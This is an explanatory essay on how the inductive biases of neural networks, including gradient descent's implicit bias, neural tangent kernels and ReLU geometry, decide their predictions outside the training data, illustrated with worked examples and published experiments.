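# How the inductive biases of neural networks determine what they predict beyond their training data

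## What decides a network's output where it has no training data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, an engineer collects training examples, each of which pairs an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, with the correct output (the target), such as the label "cat". A computer then adjusts the weights until the function's output is close to the target for every example. People use the trained function on new inputs, and it returns an output for each one, even if the input resembles nothing in the training set. The examples constrain the function only at their own inputs. Elsewhere, its values depend on the design of the network and the details of the training procedure.

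Neural networks tend to predict well near their training examples and unreliably away from them. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the same pattern in flexible learning methods, which excel where training data are dense but often get worse quickly outside those regions.

Each layer of a typical neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result (Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*). The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and setting negative ones to zero. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero, so a ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and computes a linear formula inside each. Freeborn trained a small ReLU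 network, with 697 parameters, on 262,144 grid points across a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The learned surface consisted of flat facets meeting at edges. The outermost regions extend without limit, so a ReLU network's output eventually changes linearly along any straight path away from its data.

Training starts from initial weights, which are usually random. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets, most simply by adding up the squared differences. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the direction of weight change that reduces the loss fastest and takes a small step in that direction. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a few randomly chosen examples.

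Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so many different weight settings fit the examples perfectly. Freeborn recalls a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, whose networks could fit completely random labels but still did well on new data when trained on real ones. A good fit therefore cannot explain which function a network learns. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. This bias comes partly from the architecture and any earlier training on other data. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the training procedure and from how the function depends on the weights, without any penalty in the loss. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) stress in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that changing the algorithm, or even one of its settings, can change this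 bias.

### Three ways for an input to be new

The training support is the region of input space that the training examples come from. An input can fall outside it in different ways, and *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) touches on all the main ones.

The plainest is numerical range. A network trained on values between −1 and 1 receives a 50.

An input can also differ from the training data by combining familiar parts in a new way or at a new length. Xu and colleagues train networks on graphs (points joined by links) and test them on graphs larger than any in training. A network can fail even on inputs within the range of its training data. Freeborn cites an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense on odd ones, even though an odd number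 can lie between two even numbers from the training set.

In the remaining case, cues that agreed in the training data conflict in a new input. A cue is any property of the input that helps to predict the label. If camels appear only in deserts in an image collection, the animal's shape and the sand behind it are equally good cues, but they conflict in a picture of a camel in a meadow. Xu and colleagues correctly treat this as a missing combination of features, but it deserves separate treatment because each cue alone gives a definite and different answer.

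Researchers disagree about how common extrapolation is. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define it as any prediction outside the convex hull of the training points (the smallest convex region that contains them all). They show that with more than about 100 dimensions, practically every ordinary test point meets this definition. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) responds that the relevant position is in a space of far fewer dimensions that underlies the data. Here, extrapolation means prediction on inputs outside the training support, as in Xu and colleagues, so an ordinary test photograph from the same source as the training photographs does not count. "Out of distribution" is a looser label for test inputs that come from a different distribution than the training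 inputs, and "in distribution" means that they come from the same one.

### An example with two weights

A model with two inputs and two weights is enough to show how inductive bias determines a prediction. Suppose two gauges measure an object's position along a track relative to a mark, one in feet and the other in yards, with positive numbers to the right. When the object is z yards from the mark, the input is (3z, z) and the target is z. The model computes w₁ times the first reading plus w₂ times the second.

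The model fits every possible training example as long as 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. This is one equation in two unknowns, so infinitely many weight pairs satisfy it. More examples do not narrow the choice, because each one gives the same equation.

Now suppose the gauges disagree and the input is (−3, 1), so the first gauge reads three feet to the left and the second reads one yard to the right. A model that uses only the first gauge, with weights (1/3, 0), would output −1, while a model that uses only the second, with weights (0, 1), would output +1. Other pairs of weights on the line give other outputs, and any number can be obtained from some pair.

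Gradient descent nevertheless gives a definite answer. For the single example (3, 1) with target 1 and the loss ½(3w₁ + w₂ − 1)², the gradient is the current error, 3w₁ + w₂ − 1, multiplied by the input (3, 1). Every step is therefore in the direction of (3, 1) or its opposite, so weights that start at (0, 0) stay on the line through (0, 0) and (3, 1). With a step size of 0.05, the first step leads to (0.15, 0.05), which halves the error. The next two lead to (0.225, 0.075) and (0.2625, 0.0875), and the weights converge to (0.3, 0.1), the only point on the line that fits the example. Examples with other values of z move the weights in the same direction, since each input is z times (3, 1).

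On the conflicting input, the weights (0.3, 0.1) give −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. The model mostly follows the gauge in feet.

Scale explains this, and it enters twice. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so the first weight grows three times as large as the second; that weight then multiplies a reading three times as large. The first gauge ends up with nine times the influence. For inputs (az, z) the same argument gives

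w = (a, 1) / (a² + 1),

and on the conflicting input (−a, 1) the output is (1 − a²)/(1 + a²). When a = 1 the two gauges cancel and the output is zero. Replace feet with inches, so that a = 36, and it is almost exactly −1. Replace feet with metres, so that a is about 0.91, and the output is slightly positive: the model now leans towards the other gauge. Nothing about the object or the reliability of the gauges has changed, only the unit on one dial.

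The pair (0.3, 0.1) is the minimum-norm solution, meaning that it has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the pairs that fit the data exactly. Every other fitting pair equals (0.3, 0.1) plus some multiple k of (1, −3). These two vectors are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the sum of squares is 0.1 + 10k², which is smallest when k is zero. Training finds this solution even though the loss has no penalty on large weights, because the weights start at zero and move only in directions that the data supply.

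The same holds for any linear model with more weights than examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a short proof. Each gradient is a combination of training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, and the only exact fit in that span is the minimum-norm one. Gunasekar and colleagues state more generally that if gradient descent reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one closest to its starting point, whatever the step size or batch size. Adding momentum (carrying part of the previous step into the next) doesn't change the result when the weights start at zero.

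The output on (−3, 1) depends on the starting weights. If training starts at (0, 1), the error is already zero, so the weights don't change and the output is +1. The algorithm matters too. Adam, a popular optimizer, rescales each weight's step using that weight's past gradients. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, proved that Adam, started from zero, finds weights of equal size whenever such weights can fit the data with the appropriate signs. Here the weights (0.25, 0.25) fit the data, so Adam finds them and the output is −0.5.

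| Final weights | Sum of squares | Output on (30, 10) | Output on (−3, 1) | One way to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 | 10 | −0.8 | gradient descent from (0, 0) |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.125 | 10 | −0.5 | Adam from (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 10 | +1 | gradient descent from (0, 1) |
| (1, −2) | 5 | 10 | −5 | gradient descent from (1, −2) |

All four models have the same training data and zero training error. The differences in the fourth column can only come from the bias.

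Distance from the training data is a poor guide to how much the implicit bias decides. All four models give the correct answer at ten yards (third column), even if training covered only positions within a yard of the mark. The architecture determines that answer, because a linear model that is right along a stretch of a line through the origin is right along the whole line. The input (−3, 1) is much closer to the training data, but it lies off that line, so the linear architecture leaves its output to the implicit bias. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses the word hyperpolation for prediction at such points, which lie outside the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that the training inputs span.

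### From two weights to a wide network

The span argument applies only to models that are linear in their weights, which ReLU networks are not. When a unit outputs zero on an example, that example contributes nothing to the gradient for the unit's incoming weights, so the set of examples that affect a unit can change during training. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier counterexample, with three data points in three dimensions, showing that no simple minimum-norm rule holds for every data set, even with a single ReLU. The paper's own theorems cover models of one or two ReLU units and random data with far more dimensions than examples. In that setting, gradient descent ends near the minimum-norm solution but not on it, at a distance that scales as √(n/d) for n examples spread evenly over d dimensions.

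For much larger networks, a different idealization brings the linear argument back. It uses kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity. A kernel K is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how alike they are. The prediction at a new input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training inputs:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where the coefficients α take whatever values make f match the target at every training input. Once someone has chosen the kernel, the data determine the predictions everywhere. The inductive bias is entirely in the choice of K.

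The two gauges fit this form when the kernel is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The similarity of (3, 1) to itself is 10, so a target of 1 requires α = 0.1. The similarity of (−3, 1) to (3, 1) is −9 + 1 = −8, so the prediction is 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8, as before.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernel that plays this role for a deep network. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs, taken with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a small training step that raises the output at one input also raises it at the other. (In the two-gauge model, the gradient of the output is the input itself, so the dot product of the inputs was the right kernel.) In an ordinary network, the NTK starts out random and changes as the weights change.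 Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, the NTK approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays constant during training. Because the kernel is defined for any pair of inputs, the theory covers the network's outputs both on and outside the training set.

The equivalence requires an extremely wide network, tiny gradient descent steps, and an initialization scaled so that the sum entering each unit is divided by the square root of the number of incoming connections. Each unit then changes very little during training, but the many small changes together still move the output a long way. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved a finite-width version for the squared loss in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. If a ReLU network is wide enough and its initial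 outputs are small enough, then at any given test input of unit length its final prediction is, with high probability, as close as one likes to that of kernel regression. The small initial outputs serve the same purpose as starting from (0, 0) in the example of the two gauges.

This may not describe networks in use well. Arora and colleagues compared kernels with the corresponding finite networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 11 layers and a pooling step that averages over the whole image, the kernel reached 77.43% accuracy and the trained network 82.92%. Without pooling, the kernel was slightly more accurate at six layers (66.03% against 64.11%) and much less accurate at 21 (64.09% against 75.57%). These scores are on ordinary test images, so they show that the two learn differently, but not how they differ outside the training support.

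The kernel picture's main omission is feature learning, the process by which the inner layers come to represent the data in new ways. When the kernel stays fixed, the inner representations in effect stay fixed too, and theorists call this regime "lazy". Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows that a wide network's position between this regime and a "rich" one depends in effect on a single quantity, how far training moves the hidden representations. The initial weight scale and the learning rate control this quantity, and Karkada expects practical networks to be closer to the rich end. There is much less theory for the rich regime. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that research has shifted towards feature learning, but *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) finds no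 toolkit for it comparable to the one the NTK provides. Exact statements about extrapolation therefore mostly concern the lazy regime, and experiments must test whether they carry over to networks that learn features.

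## Can training data alone settle how to extrapolate?

The two gauges always gave the same reading in training, so more data of the same kind could not narrow the choice of weights. A more varied data set would remove that ambiguity but leave others.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, but these observations don't determine where it sends 0. The rule f(x) = x gives 0. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the observations equally well because the added product is zero at all three inputs, but it gives 9. Altogether 19¹⁶ functions fit, and each of the 19 possible values at 0 comes from exactly 19¹⁵ of them.

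The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, apply counts like this to learning algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of a person who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on earlier mornings. Three mornings have eight possible histories. Any guessing rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. If all eight are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including a rule that always bets against the pattern so far.

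The no-free-lunch result depends mostly on treating all possible target functions as equally likely. This amounts to assuming that past observations hold no information about future ones, in which case nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the popular conclusion that all algorithms are equivalent. They defend the weaker claim that for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. Tom Mitchell's 1980 report *The need for biases in learning generalizations* had already made the underlying point that a learner with no inductive bias has no grounds for classifying a new case. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this as a formula in which performance depends on an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Roughly,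 a learner does well when its inductive bias favors the functions it actually encounters.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that past experience alone cannot supply the bias. The same count applies when each solved problem is treated as a single observation, so the solved problems leave every possibility open for the next one. The researchers propose a preference for short computer programs, known as Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this gives a truly universal method. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half.

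### Smooth functions that agree on a window

Engineers rarely train networks on arbitrary lookup tables. If the target is smooth, most of the functions in these counts drop out, and a reading close to two known readings cannot be far from both. Smoothness thus helps a great deal between training points. It helps much less beyond them, as Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*

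They suppose that all training inputs come from a window W, and consider two candidate functions, P₁ and P₂, that might have produced the data. The candidates are observationally equivalent on W, within a tolerance ε, if

√(E[(P₁(x) − P₂(x))²]) ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the training inputs. The left side is the typical gap between the candidates inside the window. The definition puts no limit on the gap outside it.

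Now let one of the two generate n training examples, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each output. A test is any procedure that examines the data and names a candidate. Proposition 1 states that no test can achieve a success rate above

Φ(√n ε / (2σ))

under both candidates. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5, the success rate of a coin toss.

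The proof treats the n outputs as one point in n-dimensional space. Under each candidate, the point is scattered equally in all directions around that candidate's values. The best test picks the candidate whose values are nearer the point, and it succeeds with probability Φ(d/(2σ)), where d is the distance between the two candidates' values. The squared distance is the sum of the n squared gaps between those values, and it averages at most nε². Variation in d across sets of inputs can only lower the average probability of success, which gives the bound.

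With 200 examples, noise of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.071, the bound is Φ(√200 × 0.071 / (2 × 0.5)) ≈ Φ(1.004) ≈ 0.842. With 800 examples, it rises to about 0.98. The bound applies to every selection method that uses only data from the window, including cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and scores models on that part.

Proposition 1 needs only two candidate functions, both of which can be smooth and simple, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem needs an enormous family of possible functions and no longer applies once we assume smoothness or simplicity. More data from inside the window weaken Proposition 1's conclusion, and data from outside can overturn it. An assumption that excludes one candidate, such as "the function is periodic", also settles which function to choose, but that assumption is itself an inductive bias.

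### One window, several continuations

The main example of Aguilar and colleagues pairs sin(x) with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

On [−π, π] the typical gap is 0.0016. At 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is close to 800.

They trained a network with five hidden layers on 128 noise-free values of the sine in this window and tested it on [π, 3π]. One version received x as input, and an otherwise identical version received the pair (sin x, cos x). They also tested two pre-trained models without changing their weights: TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. The errors below are average absolute errors as a percentage of the average absolute value of the target, so a model that always output zero would have an error of 100%.

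| Model | Input | Error inside the window | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | (sin x, cos x) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | past values only | not given | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | past values with sin x and cos x | not given | 1.0% |

The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and the training window covers the whole circle, so every input from [π, 3π] maps to a place where there are training data. Periodic units inside the network are another way to build in repetition. The transformation also gives the network the target as an input, since the first coordinate is sin x. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct bias helps, but not how to find one.

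Swapping the training data hardly changed the network's predictions outside the window. When the network received x and learned from the polynomial instead, these predictions missed the sine by 154.3% and the polynomial by 100.5%. After training on the sine, the errors were 155.9% and 100.6%, so the network followed neither function in either case. TimesFM, however, forecast values within 9.5% of the sine even when given values of the polynomial.

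The second pair is x² and the exponential 4^(x − 1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. The models were trained on 150 noisy examples from [1, 2] and tested on inputs up to 10. Fitting a straight line to log y against log x always gives a power law, while fitting one to log y against x always gives an exponential. The predicted curve depended far more on this choice of transformation than on the data. When trained on x², the power-law fit had an error of 3.2% and the exponential fit had an error of more than 9,999%. When trained on the exponential, the power-law fit had an error of 99.8% but came within 5.6% of x².

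A suitable transformation did not enable every model to extrapolate accurately. The x² data form a straight line in log–log form, but a neural network given the transformed data did not continue that line, and its error was 83.3%. TabPFN's error was 85.4%. Taking logarithms brings the test inputs closer to the training inputs, but they still lie outside the training range, and TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of its training outputs. TimesFM's error fell from 77.7% to 28.3% with the transformation.

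Aguilar and colleagues found a similar dependence in sequence models. They trained models to label the positions in a sequence with a repeating pattern, then tested whether the models continued the pattern past the training length. When each position was encoded as a point on a circle with the correct period, three architectures (a transformer, Mamba and S4D) mislabeled at most 0.2% of the new positions. With the standard sinusoidal encoding, they mislabeled about 98% or more, despite perfect scores within the training length. Encodings with adjustable frequencies could have represented the correct period, but training did not reliably produce it.

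### What if the data have no noise?

These experiments do not demonstrate Proposition 1, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. The sine data contain no noise. In the second pair, the gap is about 0.19 and the noise 0.2, so with 150 examples the bound is too close to 1 to restrict anything. A test designed using both candidate functions could distinguish them. At x = 3, for instance, the sine is 0.1411 and the polynomial 0.1453, so a single exact reading is enough.

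This is a fair objection to any claim that the window never contains the answer. It depends, however, on having a short list of candidates. Without the list, exact readings at x₁, …, xₙ fit

sin x + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

for every value of c, by the same trick that worked for 4, 8 and 11. All these functions are smooth, and they can take any value at a new point.

In a stronger version of the objection, we know the function exactly on the entire window. If the function is analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it around every point, then only one analytic function extends it beyond the window. But we have to assume that the function stays analytic out there, and tiny errors in the known values spoil the extrapolation. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, study samples on [−1, 1] with errors up to ε. Their best method has an error at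 x of roughly ε^α, apart from slowly varying factors. The exponent α falls from 1 at the edge of the window to 0 at a distance set by how smooth the function is. They prove that no other method can do substantially better in general.

For 1/(1 + x²), that limit is at x = √2 ≈ 1.41. If the samples are accurate to ordinary computer precision, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, then at x = 1.2 the exponent is 0.29 and the error is around 10⁻⁵, so most of the sixteen digits of accuracy are lost. At x = 1.4 the formula gives an error of about 0.6, which is larger than the function's value there. The sine is analytic everywhere and has no such fixed barrier, but *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (2018) shows that for such functions too, imperfect samples give essentially no information beyond a certain region. The no-noise objection is therefore correct in principle but of little use to someone with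 measured data and no list of candidates.

### Data from just past the boundary

A few examples from outside the window can distinguish candidates that many examples inside it cannot. Suppose we collect m examples in a narrow strip just past the boundary, with the same noise as before. By Proposition 2 of Aguilar and colleagues, the best test on the strip identifies the right candidate with probability exactly Φ(√m g / (2σ)), where g is the root-mean-square gap between the candidates at the sample points. By Corollary 3, if the gap at a distance u past the boundary is at least ru, its mean square over an evenly sampled strip of width δ is at least r²δ²/3. A strip of width √3 ε/r therefore has a root-mean-square gap of at least ε.

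The accompanying experiment fit four linear models to a noisy sine on [−π, 0]. One used sine and cosine features, two used polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and one used x alone. Cross-validation selected the sine and cosine model in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Validation on [0, π], outside the training range, selected the sine and cosine model in all 300.

But that "strip" was as wide as the training window. When Aguilar and colleagues narrowed it to about the width in Corollary 3, roughly 0.02, accuracy fell to between 57% and 69%, below cross-validation's 81.3%. The strip overtook cross-validation at a width of 0.16, about 5% of the window, and reached 99% at 0.64. Evidently, a small noisy sample can fail to detect a gap even when the gap's size is guaranteed. The method also works only if the candidate functions diverge within the strip. If they diverge only beyond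 it, the original problem recurs at the strip's far edge.

### Real data and imperfect biases

Aguilar and colleagues tested extrapolation on real data that follow a known law. They trained models to predict the orbital periods of 1,881 exoplanets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, then tested them on 481 planets farther out. A linear model of the logarithms of distance and stellar mass had 3.8% error on the outer planets and recovered an exponent of 1.493 for distance, close to the 1.5 in Kepler's third law. A neural network trained on the untransformed values had 6.9% error on the inner planets and 79.0% on the outer ones. When trained on the logarithms, the network still had 60.9% error on the outer planets.

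A network was trained to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals, then tested on slides from another. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.998 on the familiar hospitals and 0.754 on the new one. Correcting for differences in dye raised the score on the new hospital to 0.984 and made runs with different random seeds agree much more closely. A cruder adjustment of each image's colour channels, which did not model the physics of the dye, reached 0.987, so the essential step was removing the hospitals' colour differences.

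The DNA test is harder to interpret. Small transformers learned from yeast DNA to recognize fragments that code for proteins. On the same ranking measure, the standard versions scored between 0.45 and 0.82 on five other organisms, and a version with features based on the genetic code scored between 0.75 and 0.96. But that version also scored 0.96 on unseen yeast DNA, where the standard versions scored at most 0.78, so this comparison does not isolate the features' effect on extrapolation.

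In practice a bias will often be only partly right. Aguilar and colleagues tested this case on synthetic periodic functions. With two inputs and a frequency 10% too low, the typical error inside the window was 0.004, slightly better than the 0.008 with the correct frequency. Outside the window, the error was 0.258 with the low frequency, 0.008 with the correct one and 0.554 with no transformation. With four interacting inputs, applying the correct transformation to only one, two or three of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60 outside the window, worse than the 0.35 from transforming none.

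## What does a ReLU network predict far from its data?

A ReLU network fitted to a curve must eventually continue it as a straight line outside the training window, however the curve bends inside the window, because the network's units can switch on and off in only finitely many patterns.

At any input, some units are on, meaning that their weighted sum is positive, and the rest are off. As long as this pattern stays the same, each unit either outputs its sum or outputs zero, so the network only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds constants. Its output is then an affine function of the input x, a linear function plus a constant, written Vx + a. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives V and a for a network of any depth and describes the regions where each formula applies. Because each unit is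 either on or off, a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N regions. Within a region, each unit's condition confines the input to one side of a flat boundary, so the region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Networks with convolutional layers, residual layers or pooling are also affine on each of a finite number of convex regions.

Now follow a ray outward from the origin. If the ray left a region and later came back, the segment between the two visits would lie inside the region, by convexity, so the ray could not have left. It can therefore visit each region only once. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there, and from then on the output along it is a straight line. (Hein and colleagues use this fact to explain why classifiers can become extremely confident far from their data.)

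A network with two hidden units shows the effect:

f(x) = relu(x) + 2 relu(x − 1).

The network outputs 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 3x − 2 when x is above 1. Its output equals x² at x = 0, 1 and 2. At x = 10 it outputs 28, while x² is 100, and at x = −5 it outputs 0, while x² is 25.

The output must eventually follow a straight line, but the geometry doesn't determine its slope or where it starts. Adding c·relu(x − 2) to this network changes nothing at the three data points and makes the final slope 3 + c. With c = −3, the output stays at 4 from x = 2 onward. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, prove that for any finite set of one-dimensional data, there is a ReLU network that joins neighboring points with straight segments and is constant beyond the outermost points. Adding relu(x − 1000) instead would put the last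 bend at x = 1000. To rule out such functions, we need to know something about training.

### What training adds

Xu and colleagues supply a result about training in their Theorem 1. It concerns a two-layer ReLU network, with one hidden layer and an output layer, trained with the squared loss in the kernel regime, the infinite-width idealization in which the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. Choose any direction v and let x₀ = tv. Then for any h > 0,

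f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) → βᵥh as t → ∞,

where βᵥ is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. Moreover, for any ε > 0, a distance t = O(1/ε) is enough to ensure that

|(f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀))/h − βᵥ| < ε.

The slope approaches its final value at a rate of O(1/t), so going ten times as far cuts the bound on the remaining difference to a tenth. Counting linear regions could not prove this, because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many of them.

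The proof uses the fact that kernel regression is a minimum-norm linear fit to a fixed set of features. Each random weight vector w defines a unit that provides some of these features. When the unit is on, its features are the input x, with an extra entry of 1 for the bias, and the weighted sum w·x. When it is off, they are zero. Training gives each feature a coefficient that is the same for every input. If no unit switched on or off along the ray, the features would change linearly, and so would the output. Any curvature must therefore come from units that switch, so the proof bounds how many do.

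A unit is on at the point tv if w·(tv, 1) is positive. Dividing by t does not change the sign, so this is the same as w·(v, 1/t) being positive. As t grows, (v, 1/t) turns towards (v, 0). If v has length 1, the angle between them is arctan(1/t), which is less than 1/t. The random vectors w are equally likely to point in any direction, so the share of units whose state differs between these two vectors is this angle divided by π. This share is about 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100.

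The average slope from x₀ to x₀ + hv has two parts. One comes from the units that are on at x₀, and it differs from its limit by O(1/t), because only that share of units have yet to reach their final state. The other comes from units that switch between x₀ and x₀ + hv. Their share is roughly h/(t(t + h)), up to a constant. Their features can be as large as t, and the slope calculation divides by h, so their contribution is about

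(t/h) × h/(t(t + h)) = 1/(t + h).

Both errors therefore disappear at the rate in the theorem.

The distance t is measured from the origin, not from the edge of the data, which matters when the data lie far to one side of the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyzes the same kind of network when all the training inputs are very far from the origin in one direction. Near the origin, which is far outside the training support in this case, the prediction is approximately quadratic. This is compatible with Theorem 1, which describes the prediction only as t goes to infinity along a ray.

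### Does the output become straight right away?

Under a bound of O(1/t), predictions could still curve for a long way beyond the data, and the theorem does not cover deeper networks or networks of ordinary width. Xu and colleagues tested these cases by training networks on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions of one, two or eight inputs. The networks had two or four layers, with 64, 128 or 512 units per layer. The researchers varied the initial learning rate from 0.001 to 0.05 and the batch size from 32 to 128, and used both standard and kernel-style initialization. They tried more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings.

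For each trained network, they chose 5,000 random directions and recorded its outputs from the edge of the training region to ten times the region's range beyond it. They then fit a straight line to the outputs in each direction and computed R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a line. The paper's main text gives R² as always above 0.99, but the appendix gives a more careful figure, with over 96% of the results above 0.99.

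This is good evidence that the outputs are nearly straight over long distances in networks outside the kernel regime. It is weaker evidence that they become straight immediately, as Xu and colleagues conclude, because a bend near the start of such a long stretch barely lowers R². If the output stayed flat for the first tenth of the stretch and then rose at a constant slope, R² would still be about 0.997, even though the bend would be a full training range away from the data.

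Plots of individual networks support the stronger conclusion in simple cases. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, with five random seeds for each. Outside the data, the networks typically continued the function's trend near the boundary. For a parabola, this continuation is close to the tangent. If a network is trained on x² over [−3, 3], the tangent at the right edge is 6x − 9, which equals 27 at x = 6, while the parabola equals 36. The error keeps growing unless the target is a straight line in that direction.

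### What determines the slope of the final line?

Theorem 1 gives no simple formula for βᵥ, but more exact results exist for networks with one input and one hidden layer. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) works out which functions fit the data with the smallest weights, measured by half the sum of their squares, excluding bias terms. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, adds this same preference to training.

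A unit a·relu(wx + b) changes the slope of the output by |aw| at its bend. Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so many weight settings produce the same bend. The cheapest has |a| = |w| and costs ½(a² + w²) = |aw|, exactly the change in slope. Savarese and colleagues prove that the minimum cost of a whole function is the larger of two quantities:

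- the total amount by which its slope changes, counting increases and decreases alike;
- the absolute value of its far-left slope plus its far-right slope.

The second quantity is needed because even a function with no bends requires nonzero weights. To output x, the network must combine units such as relu(x) − relu(−x), which gives a weight penalty of 2.

Applied to the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), this rule does not pick a single function. The slopes between the points are 1 and 3. If the outer slopes are L on the left and R on the right, with L at most 1 and R at most 3, the total change is (1 − L) + 2 + (3 − R) = 6 − (L + R). The larger of this and L + R is smallest when L + R = 3. Any L from 0 to 1 will do, with R = 3 − L. The network from the start of this section has L = 0 and R = 3. Another minimum-norm fit is

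g(x) = 2 − relu(2 − x) + 2 relu(x − 1),

which has L = 1 and R = 2. Both networks use two hidden units, fit the data perfectly and cost 3, but g gives 20 at x = 10 and −5 at x = −5, where f gives 28 and 0. Even the position of the last bend is open. The slope could stay at 3 until x = 1000 before falling to 2, at no extra cost.

Savarese and colleagues observed the same freedom in trained networks. They fit ten points with 20 hidden units and then with 100, using a very small weight penalty. The two networks learned different functions, but both reached the minimum cost.

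Small changes to the rule can remove this freedom. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) adds a linear term, ax + b, to the network and does not penalize a or b, so the penalty depends only on the total change in slope. Hanin proves that, beyond the data, every minimum-norm fit continues the line through the last two data points on each side. For the three points above, the outer slopes are 1 and 3, and the fit is unique. With more points, the fit may not be unique between them. For example, where the data bend upward at both ends of an interval, the fit can follow any of a range of convex curves.

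Another change is to include the units' constants in the penalty. A bend at position p then adds √(1 + p²) times as much to the penalty as before, so bends far from the origin are penalized heavily. The penalty rises to 1 + 2√2 ≈ 3.83 for f and √5 + 2√2 ≈ 5.06 for g, which breaks the tie in favor of f. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) found in experiments that including the constants gives fits with few bends, while leaving them out gives fits with many.

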